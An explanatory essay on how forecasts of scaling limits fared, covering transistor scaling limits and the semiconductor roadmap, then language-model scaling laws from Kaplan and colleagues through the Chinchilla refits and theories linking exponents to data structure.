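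Designers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Making a single processor larger had become a poor use of them. In the data of Danowitz and colleagues, performance rises only as the 0.46 power of a core's area, so doubling the area adds less than 40 percent. Power consumption rises much faster than performance, and the National Research Council cites an exponent of 1.73 for Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, with the effect of better transistors removed. At that exponent, two cores that each run at half the performance of a large one together use about 60 percent of its power and can do the same total work.

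This workaround kept total performance growing, but voltage still did not fall as it once had. It works only for tasks that programmers can divide into parts that run at the same time. A program written as a single sequence of steps used to run faster on each new generation of chips without any change to its code, but it gained almost nothing from more cores at the same clock speed.

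## Forecasts of the limits of chip scaling, and how they turned out

The 1974 rules identified a quantity that would not scale, but unlike other forecasts based on the same physics, they gave no size or date at which that quantity would stop progress.

### The smallest transistor of 1972

Two years before the full scaling rules appeared, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead asked how small a field-effect transistor could get. They considered two main ways it could fail. The electric field can break down the insulator under the gate, or the depletion regions of the source and drain can meet. Critchlow reports that they projected a 2-volt transistor with a channel 0.4 micrometres long and an insulator 14 nanometres thick.

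This was a bold projection at the time. When Dennard told a conference that same year that IBM's new transistor needed a 20-nanometre insulator, people in the audience laughed, because many engineers thought 100 nanometres was near the practical minimum.

Commercial chips passed Hoeneisen and Mead's figure in about 1995, when the industry reached its 350-nanometre generation. In 1999 Critchlow cited 1.8-volt chips with channels shorter than 0.15 micrometres and insulators about 4 nanometres thick. The field across an insulator is the voltage divided by the thickness, which gives about 1.4 million volts per centimetre for the 1972 design and 4.5 million for the later chips. Manufacturers had learned to make oxide that could safely withstand a field three times as strong. Hoeneisen and Mead had identified real causes of failure, but better manufacturing reduced the size at which those failures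 occurred. Intel's 2007 processors had features as small as 35 nanometres, less than a tenth of the 1972 figure.

A simple extrapolation came closer. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) noted that the smallest features on commercial chips had shrunk by about 13 percent a year since 1958, and projected that they would reach 0.1 micrometres around 2000. The industry was at 0.18 micrometres in 1999 and 0.13 in 2001. But a trend line doesn't show where the trend will end, so the 1988 paper also used physical laws to address that question.

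### The ten-year guideline of 1995

Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995), in *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, set out a guideline for the next ten years of logic chips. They expected that the problems caused by threshold voltage not scaling and by electrons tunneling through thin gate insulators would stay manageable until 2004.

The forecasts were about a year off. Tunneling became noticeable in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as strong two years later. Leakage below the threshold voltage became a significant part of total power in the 90-nanometre generation, which went into production in 2003.

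The forecast looks even better when judged by feature size. Davari and colleagues assumed that a new generation would arrive every three years, as in the past, which would have taken chips from 350 nanometres in 1995 to 130 nanometres in 2004. Chipmakers instead moved to a two-year cycle and reached 130 nanometres in 2001, and the serious trouble came one generation later. However, this forecast was easy to get right. Davari and colleagues predicted only that the problems would not become severe within ten years, so they would also have been correct if the problems had never become severe.

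Designers had learned by then to build circuits that tolerated more leakage, though no redesign had removed the threshold problem. Critchlow noted in 1999 that threshold voltages could go lower than engineers had considered practical a few years earlier.

### The Red Brick Wall

From 1992 the American semiconductor industry, later joined by Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, published a roadmap of the technical values that chips would need over the next 15 years. The roadmap coloured a value white if a solution existed, yellow if engineers were still pursuing one, and red if none was known, according to Semiconductor Digest. The industry called the red area the "Red Brick Wall". MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* describes an earlier edition that already showed a lot of red after 2003, below 100 nanometres.

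The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999) named the gate and its insulator as the most pressing problem from the 100-nanometre generation onward. Burggraaf (2000), in *IEDM 1999 focused on CMOS solutions*, reports that the roadmap expected trouble with insulators between 1.0 and 1.5 nanometres thick, possibly beginning in 2005. The next full edition (2001) warned that the industry could face this problem as early as 2003. Trouble was still expected at the same size, but chips were shrinking faster than planned, so the 100-nanometre generation was now due two years sooner.

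This was the most accurate of the forecasts that gave a date. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007) recount in *The High-k Solution* that Intel's insulators had thinned to 1.2 nanometres, or five atoms, by the 90-nanometre generation of 2003. They were no thinner in the next generation.

But transistors kept shrinking in their other dimensions while the insulator stayed at 1.2 nanometres, so scaling continued. The 1999 edition had warned that the wall could block further scaling under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one and a half to two years. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) went further, reporting that the law was "about to be repealed", based on an article by Intel's Paul Packan.

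The 2001 edition of the roadmap also correctly predicted a remedy, a new insulating material that chips might need by around 2005. The forecast was that low-power chips for portable devices would probably need it first, because leakage drains their batteries. Intel's first processors with the material went on sale in November 2007, about two years later than predicted, and they were high-performance chips rather than the low-power ones the roadmap had expected. According to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), Robert Doering of Texas Instruments expected the material to be ready for high-volume, low-power devices only in the 32-nanometre generation.

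### How a thicker insulator stopped the tunneling

The wave that describes where an electron might be extends through an insulator a few atoms thick, so some electrons appear on the other side. In silicon dioxide, the insulator chipmakers had always used, the resulting current became significant at thicknesses below about 2 nanometres and approached 100 amperes per square centimetre near 1 nanometre.

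A thicker insulator would stop the current but also weaken the gate, because the charge that a gate draws into the channel for each volt depends on its capacitance. This capacitance is proportional to k/t, where t is the insulator's thickness and k is its permittivity, a measure of how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 3.9. A 7.2-nanometre layer of a material with six times that k has the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons can tunnel through it.

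The principle was simple, but finding a usable material took about a decade. Intel began its research around 1996. The 1997 roadmap prompted a joint effort in which 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulators and gates. Bohr and colleagues say that every insulator they tried in the first two years worked poorly, because charge became trapped in the uneven surface and the test devices behaved differently each time they were charged. Depositing the material one layer of atoms at a time solved that problem.

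The transistors they then built were hard to turn on, and current moved slowly through them, because the new insulator interacted with the silicon gate above it. Metal gates fixed both problems, but the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit needed different metals, and most metals with the right electrical properties could not survive the heat of the usual manufacturing process. Intel changed the order of the steps to add the gate last, which many competitors considered too difficult.

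The finished design reduced leakage through the gate more than tenfold. In 2003, Intel had announced a reduction of more than 100-fold for the new material.

### Why the other leak remained

Taur (2002) described two kinds of leakage: tunneling through a gate insulator only a few atomic layers thick, and leakage from source to drain, which grows as voltages fall while the thermal voltage kT/q does not.

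The current from source to drain does not cross the insulator. A better insulator can give the gate firmer control of the energy barrier in the channel, but it cannot change kT/q, so each tenfold cut in leakage still takes at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage at room temperature.

The new transistors eased the problem. Compared with the previous generation, they could carry 25 percent more current with the same leakage below threshold, or the same current with less than a fifth of the leakage. But Bohr and colleagues say that, for many years, each new generation had raised this leakage about threefold in exchange for 30 percent more current. At that rate, a fivefold reduction offsets about one and a half generations of growth in leakage, after which the same trade-off returns.

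### Obstacles, dates and remedies

These forecasts correctly identified insulator breakdown, tunneling and subthreshold leakage as obstacles. The roadmap's range for the insulator thickness that would cause trouble also included the thickness at which thinning stopped. The forecast dates were less reliable because they depended on the industry's pace as well as on physics. Schedules that assumed a three-year cycle were wrong because the industry followed a two-year one, though the physical limits were unchanged.

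Forecasters had the least success in judging which obstacles engineers would overcome. ITRS acknowledged this in 2001. The roadmap's stated purpose was to identify barriers and when the industry would probably reach them, not to pick the most likely solutions. It explained that red marked both values that the industry would eventually achieve, perhaps late, and values that it never would, because either a workaround would make them irrelevant or progress would end.

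Physics gave some indication of which limit engineers might avoid. Tunneling depends on the thickness of the insulator, and a different material could in principle let engineers make it thicker without losing capacitance. Thermal leakage depends on temperature, and changing that means cooling the chip. But that did not make a new material likely to work. John Suehle of the US standards agency NIST told Physics Today that engineers had never expected to commercialize high-permittivity (high-κ) insulators, because defects in them trapped charge. As late as July 2006, Dennard and colleagues wrote that insulator scaling was over "unless a high-κ solution succeeds".

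By then Intel had already made a working test chip with a billion of the new transistors. Intel (2003) had also announced that the materials could enter its products as early as 2007, in the 45-nanometre generation, and this proved correct. Intel had built successful transistors before making this forecast, and that laboratory result made the date predictable. The forecast therefore doesn't show that the remedy could have been predicted from the theory of the obstacle.

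### The forecasts that missed the stall

Forecasts of speed and voltage look less accurate than forecasts of obstacles, which have a favourable record. Intel (2001) predicted that processors in about 2007 would have a billion transistors and run at close to 20 gigahertz on less than one volt. The 2001 roadmap's speed forecast was more cautious, but it also projected that voltage would keep falling. The Pentium 4's clock speed peaked at 3.8 gigahertz, according to Low End Mac.

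| Quantity | Intel's forecast for about 2007 | Roadmap's target for 2007 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 1 billion | not compared | 820 million in a four-core model |
| Clock frequency | near 20 GHz | 6.7 GHz | Pentium 4 peaked at 3.8 GHz |
| Supply voltage | below 1 V | 0.7 V | still near 1 V |

The roadmap continued these trends to 2016, with a clock of 28.8 gigahertz and a supply of 0.4 volts. But it also warned that leakage in switched-off transistors rose tenfold per generation even in low-power chips, and that within 15 years the power of fast processors would exceed what their packages could handle by a factor of 25. It gave chip designers the task of closing the gap.

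These figures were targets that the industry had to meet for the trends to continue, so it is not entirely fair to treat them as forecasts. The roadmap called it a serious mistake to assume that every number in it would come true. Still, a reader who took them as a best estimate would not have expected the most important break in the history of chip scaling, which came only a few years later.

The forecasts erred in both directions. The 1999 roadmap overestimated the harm from the insulator limit, while the 2001 roadmap assumed a way around the voltage limit that engineers never found. Anyone who had concluded from the 1972 estimate that engineers always find a workaround would have wrongly expected voltages to keep falling.

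### Why Moore's law lasted longer

Moore's law relates the number of transistors on a chip to time, and nobody has derived it from a mechanism the way Dennard and colleagues derived their rules. It still continued after voltage scaling stopped. Intel's forecast for 2007 was about 22 percent too high for transistor count but about five times too high for clock speed.

One reason is that a transistor count depends on fewer conditions. Dennard's rules require dimensions and voltages to fall in proportion, whereas the count can keep rising as long as transistors take up less area, even if they run hotter or more slowly than the rules allow. *Practical Strategies for Power-Efficient Computing Technologies* describes how the industry kept up its gains in speed and density for a time by accepting higher power consumption.

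Shape of Code argues that Moore's law required Dennard scaling, since a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. This is true if the transistors all keep switching faster. But designers held clock speeds down and switched off idle circuits, and Shape of Code also notes that transistors kept shrinking after Dennard scaling halted in 2007.

Moore's law was also a goal. The roadmap's starting question was what the industry had to develop to keep up with it, and 839 experts contributed to the 2001 edition. Any invention that raised the transistor count was acceptable, whatever its mechanism. James Meindl, an electrical engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told SpaceNews that the industry had always needed "clever inventions that couldn't be predicted". The search for a new insulator shows how predicting a break could help bring about the invention that averted it.

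But a shared goal cannot be the whole explanation, because the same companies missed the same roadmap's targets for voltage and clock speed. Coordinated effort kept the transistor count rising because there were still ways to make transistors smaller, but no affordable material or manufacturing step could change the thermal voltage.

The end of Moore's law was also difficult to forecast because the law had no derivation. The 2001 roadmap forecast that new chip generations would arrive every three years instead of every two after 2001, but they kept arriving every two years, with the 90-nanometre generation in 2003 and the 45-nanometre one in 2007. Shape of Code reports that shrinkage slowed from about 2014 and that the names of generations no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. It gives 2014 as a possible end date for the law, but notes that others choose 2010 and that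 Intel still promotes the law. Gordon Moore recalled that Stephen Hawking, when asked what would limit the law, named the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter. Moore agreed, but these limits don't show when the law would end.

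## The first predicted failure point of language-model scaling

Like Moore's law, the scaling law for language models began as a fit with no derivation, but its discoverers calculated a point beyond which it could not continue. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss fell as a power law of whichever input was in short supply.

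| Input in short supply | Fitted loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16 percent lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20 percent lower |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11 percent lower |

The unit of compute here is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The compute law assumes that developers divide their compute optimally between model size and data.

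None of these formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, but they knew the loss could not fall to zero. They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, and that this made it difficult to know when to trust the laws.

### Two trends that cannot both continue

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6·N·D operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model can be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that most of any increase in compute, C, should go into model size. The best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times as large and trained on less than twice as much text.

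This slow growth in data leads to a contradiction:

1. A model trained in the recommended way sees about 2 × 10^10 · C^0.27 tokens.
2. The data law gives the lowest loss that any model, however large, can reach with that much text. Substituting the number of tokens from step 1, this limit falls as C^(−0.026).
3. The compute law falls as C^(−0.050), nearly twice as steeply on logarithmic axes.
4. At some budget the compute law must therefore predict a loss lower than the data allow.

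The constants in the paper's appendix show where this happens.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens used | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The lines cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, 1.2 trillion parameters, 250 billion tokens and a loss of 1.67. Kaplan and colleagues gave rounded figures of 10,000 petaflop/s-days, 1 trillion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. Only the token counts differ much. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

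The crossing is so uncertain because the two lines are nearly parallel. Raising or lowering one line by 1 percent changes the compute at the crossing by a factor of 1.5. The paper also gives a slightly different formula for data growth, 4 × 10^10 · C^0.26, which puts the crossing at about 10^5 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.49.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws had to break down at or before the crossing, which follows from the arithmetic. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in its text, so that 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, which is its irreducible loss. This conjecture has much less support, because the crossing depends on how much text the training recipe uses, which need not be related to how predictable the text is. Kaplan and colleagues noted that adding random tokens to every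 text would raise the loss without changing the compute at which the lines cross.

### When training runs reached the crossing

Ten thousand petaflop/s-days is about 9 × 10^23 operations. This is the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss. Training with the larger batches that Kaplan and colleagues recommended to save time would double it.

Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest model in a table in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), had reached the predicted crossing by March 2022. It had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10^23 operations. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, clearly passed the crossing a month later, at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

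Megatron-Turing NLG was close to the calculated crossing in both data and compute, so developers had followed the scaling recommendation almost to the point where scaling was predicted to fail. They had little reason to keep following it, because Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown that the recommendation was wrong.

### How equal growth removed the contradiction

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways:

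- **Training curves:** they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50.
- **Fixed budgets:** they compared models of different sizes at each of nine levels of compute, which gave C^0.49.
- **A formula for the loss:** they fitted a floor plus one power law in N and another in D, which gave C^0.46.

All three imply that parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate, so each should roughly triple when compute grows tenfold.

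When data grows as C^0.5, the limit in Kaplan and colleagues' data law falls as C^(−0.048). The loss predicted by their compute law falls only slightly faster, as C^(−0.050), so the two lines would not meet at any conceivable budget. The formula for the loss rules out the contradiction altogether because it includes the shortage of data in every prediction, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had derived their compute trend from a formula for model size and training steps that assumed unlimited data.

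Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, about two-thirds of the amount at the crossing. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large collection of texts and correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in a broad academic exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The loss comparison slightly favors Chinchilla, since its larger training set may have contained more of the test text.

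Kaplan and colleagues had therefore predicted that the power law would break by flattening, and roughly where. Training on more text removed the break, which was possible because growing the data slowly was a recommendation, not a physical constraint like the thermal voltage in a transistor.

Developers have since increased training data much faster than model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and 1,875 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is close to the compute at the crossing, but the model has less than 1 percent of the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues expected there. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model costs less to run.

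### Why the first fits were biased

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so losses measured early in a run, before the learning rate had dropped, were higher than those a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length.

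Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73 for batch size (the number of tokens processed per step). They then corrected one feature at a time.

| Setup | Exponent of best model size, Reddit-linked text | Exponent, general web text |
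|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 percent in the larger models and 90 percent in the smallest. Warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models needed extra text to get through it. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

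Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implied that matching the learning-rate decay to each run would resolve the disagreement over how to divide compute. Doing so changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.5 without any decay. Decay lowers the loss, but it doesn't explain the disagreement.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. It took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the best model size grows as C^0.46, and simulated training for 20 models in the original size range. Leaving out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, raised the fitted exponent to 0.74. An experiment with five tiny models showed the same pattern, with an exponent of 0.49 for all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. But leaving out the embeddings cannot be the only cause of the higher exponent,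 since the calculation matches the adjusted value of 0.73 and does not account for the warmup that helped produce the original 0.88.

All these errors shrink as models grow, so the original exponent applied only near the scales where it was measured. Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated it several orders of magnitude beyond their data.

The original compute trend was also straight partly by luck. Porian and colleagues found that poor settings had raised the loss of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the count had understated their compute. On a graph, the two errors nearly cancelled. With correct accounting and larger budgets, the trend bends as the loss approaches a floor. The reconciliation by simulation shows how much omitting the floor matters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), but a power law with no floor, fitted to small simulated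 models without their embeddings, has an exponent of only −0.066. Kaplan and colleagues had measured −0.057 before adjusting for batch size.

Porian and colleagues also fitted a power law with a floor to small runs in their corrected setup, then tested its forecast by training one model with about 8 × 10^19 operations. The model's loss of 2.943 was consistent with the predicted trend. The same kind of curve extrapolated poorly with the uncorrected settings. This is good evidence for the corrected method, although the test used only about a ten-thousandth of the compute at the predicted crossing.

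### The floor that replaced the crossing

The published formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" derived the shape of its loss curve by splitting the loss into three parts: the unpredictability of text, the shortfall of the best possible model with N parameters, and the further shortfall from training on only D tokens. The derivation does not supply the constants. Theory for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 1/2 for both power laws, well above the fitted values, and the loss floor of 1.69 is the value that made the curve fit best.

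Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that it was not in fact the best fit. They recovered 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, set aside five outliers, and fitted the same formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The floor and the data exponent both differ significantly from the published values. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of adding them up and therefore stopped too early. The same mistake explains their narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published fit even worse.

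At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, in line with their other two methods. The refit removes this inconsistency, since it also gives about 20. The advice to scale data and parameters together therefore still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

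However, the two versions give substantially different forecasts of the loss. The table compares them for Chinchilla and for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens, which would take about 20,000 times as much compute.

| | Published formula | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible part | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss of the larger model | 1.75 | 1.84 |
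| Reducible part | 0.056 | 0.027 |

The published formula and the refit predict total losses for Chinchilla that differ by less than 2 percent, but for the larger model the published formula leaves twice as much room for improvement. The unrounded original constants still leave room for an improvement of 0.050, so rounding does not explain the difference. The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, slightly more than the refit's distance between the larger model and the floor, so a forecaster could not tell from this fit whether such a model had achieved nearly all of the possible gains or only half of them.

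The published floor of 1.69 is close to the entropy of 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured, but the match is little evidence for their conjecture. The two groups used different texts and different ways of dividing text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that changing the tokens rescales the loss. The refit has also moved the floor away from 1.7. The floor estimates entropy only if the rest of the loss shrinks according to the two power laws, because a fit would count any part of the loss that barely changed across the measured models as part of the floor.

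The revised law makes the supply of text a more immediate limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens, far more than anyone was using. If developers had only 15 trillion tokens and used each once, even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.77 under the published formula, or 1.85 under the refit.

### How firmly the data fix an extrapolation

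The predictions remained uncertain even after the fitting program was corrected. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard procedure to four sets of training results, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. They searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

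Part of that spread came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible. A better search would narrow the range, but in an artificial data set, two fits within 1 percent of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive formula used by Hoffmann and colleagues with a version that lets the effects of model size and data interact, as the 2020 formula did. When both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, their errors in the most distant extrapolation were similar, at 2.5 for the additive formula and 2.3 for the other. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the errors were 9.8 and 1.6, although the additive formula still explained 95 percent of the variation in the data.

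Hoffmann and colleagues observed that, at their highest compute budgets, the best model size grew more slowly than a power law predicts. They left this curvature out of their fits. If it continues, the rule of growing model size and training data in equal proportion also holds only over a limited range, and the best large models will be smaller than it recommends.

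## Theories that derive neural scaling from the structure of the data

Many sets of constants fit the same training runs, so better fitting alone probably won't show where the loss of language models will level off. A theory could help if it derived the exponent, or the point where the power law ends, from something other than the loss curve. In one family of theories, both come from the training data.

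These theories share the idea that data contain many patterns, ranked from common to rare, whose importance falls as a power of their rank. Models learn the most important patterns first, and the reducible loss is the total importance of the patterns not yet learned. Suppose the pattern of rank k adds 1/k² to the loss. After a model has learned the first 10 patterns, its reducible loss is about 0.095. After the first 100, it is about 0.00995, roughly a tenth as much. More generally, if importance falls as k^(−(1+α)), the reducible loss after n patterns falls as n^(−α).

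A break in the list of patterns would therefore cause a break in the loss. Researchers proposed three versions of this idea between 2020 and 2023, but none could determine a language model's exponent from separate measurements. A theory published in 2026 did so for two small text datasets.

### The dimension of the data

A small colour photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but photographs of animals vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the animal's pose and the angle of the light. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assumed that a network reduces its data to a surface with d independent directions. They called this surface the data manifold and d its intrinsic dimension. The exponent follows in three steps:

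1. A network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N regions. In d dimensions, the width of a region, s, shrinks as N^(−1/d).
2. Within each region the network approximates the true function by a straight piece. If the function is smooth, the error grows as s².
3. The usual measures of loss grow as the square of the error, so the reducible loss falls as s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

With d = 8, halving the width of the regions takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss to a sixteenth, so the exponent is −0.5. Strictly, 4/d is the line's minimum steepness, because the loss can fall faster if the network exploits any special simplicity in the data.

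The theory did well in controlled experiments. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimate was close to the value implied by the measured exponent. Changing the loss function changed the exponent as predicted. They also built teachers from two independent parts, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger part, as the theory predicted. A small image classifier also matched the formula quite well.

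For language, the measured dimension did not match the one implied by the scaling exponent. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. This result satisfies the inequality, but a forecast from the measured dimension alone would have been an exponent of 0.044 or less. Ten times as many parameters would then lower the loss by at most about 10 percent instead of 16. Their method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens they found a dimension of only about 7, which suggests that no single number describes the manifold of language.

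The theory offers a reason why scaling in language has lasted so long. In 53 dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes about 9 × 10^15 times as many parameters. Over the whole range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the regions would have narrowed by only about a quarter. With so little change in resolution, the networks would probably not have reached a finer structure in the data that would alter the slope.

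Sharma and Kaplan gave three reasons why the power law might end. The network may start to overfit a limited data set, or the loss may reach the floor set by randomness in the data. The data manifold may also have extra directions so thin that only a very large model can resolve them. Once models begin to resolve those directions, the manifold's effective dimension d rises and the exponent 4/d falls, so the loss improves more slowly but does not plateau. The theory does not give the thickness of these directions, so it cannot predict when this would happen.

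They did predict that the logarithm of the size of the largest model on the power law would grow in proportion to d. To check this, they chose a loss of 0.006 as a stand-in for the floor and measured how large a student had to be to reach it. But if the loss falls as N^(−4/d), the logarithm of that size must grow in proportion to d, so the check largely repeats the test of the exponent. When the students' power laws ended, the cause seemed to be failed optimization or limited numerical precision, neither of which the theory includes.

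### Which resource runs short

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory from model size to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss exponent for a very large model again depends on the dimension d. They called this resolution-limited scaling. They also linked the data's geometry to the list of patterns, using a simplified linear model in which the patterns' importance falls as a power law whose exponent depends on d. The loss then has the same exponent for parameters as for data.

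The loss scales differently when the growing resource is not the bottleneck. If the dataset grows while the model stays small, the loss approaches a plateau set by the model's size, and the gap above that plateau shrinks as 1/D whatever the data are. Bahri and colleagues called this variance-limited scaling and found it in real networks as well as in the linear model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) clarifies that the two kinds of scaling occur together, with an exponent that depends on the data for the bottleneck resource and an exponent of −1 for any other.

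The exponent determines how abruptly a plateau sets in. With the exponent of −1 that Bahri and colleagues predict, ten times as much data removes 90 percent of the remaining gap to the plateau. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the data term keeps its exponent of −0.28 even when the model is the bottleneck, so ten times as much data removes just under half of the gap. If Bahri and colleagues are right, a developer short of either data or model size would see returns from the other shrink much faster than that formula predicts. The theory and the formula do not directly conflict, because more data also meant longer training in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, whereas the theory concerns the amount of data alone.

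Bahri and colleagues also tested what determines the exponent. It changed considerably when they switched image data sets or added noise to the images, but not when they merged the categories that the network had to distinguish. This favours explanations based on the input data over theories in which the network itself fixes the exponent. However, they found a clear relation between the exponent and the measured dimension only in student-teacher experiments, not for standard image data.

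### Skills learned one at a time

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues replaced the smooth manifold with a list of separate skills and facts, which they called quanta, such as the ability to continue a numbered list. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the kth most frequently used quantum is used with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum and every quantum improves the predictions that use it by the same amount. The reducible loss then falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of quanta learned.

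The model gives different exponents for parameters and data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). More data helps less, because each further quantum is rarer than the last. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the rarest quantum it can learn from D examples has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, ten times the parameters cut the reducible loss to a tenth, but ten times the data cut it only to about a third.

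The fits in the previous section allow a rough check of this relation. The last column applies the formula to each fitted parameter exponent.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by the quantization model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.26 |

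Michaud and colleagues took some encouragement from the fit published by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose exponents are closer to Michaud's formula than to being equal. The refit gives nearly equal exponents, as the linear models of Bahri and colleagues imply, and so removes that support. Michaud and colleagues had already judged the exponents from earlier studies too messy to decide the matter.

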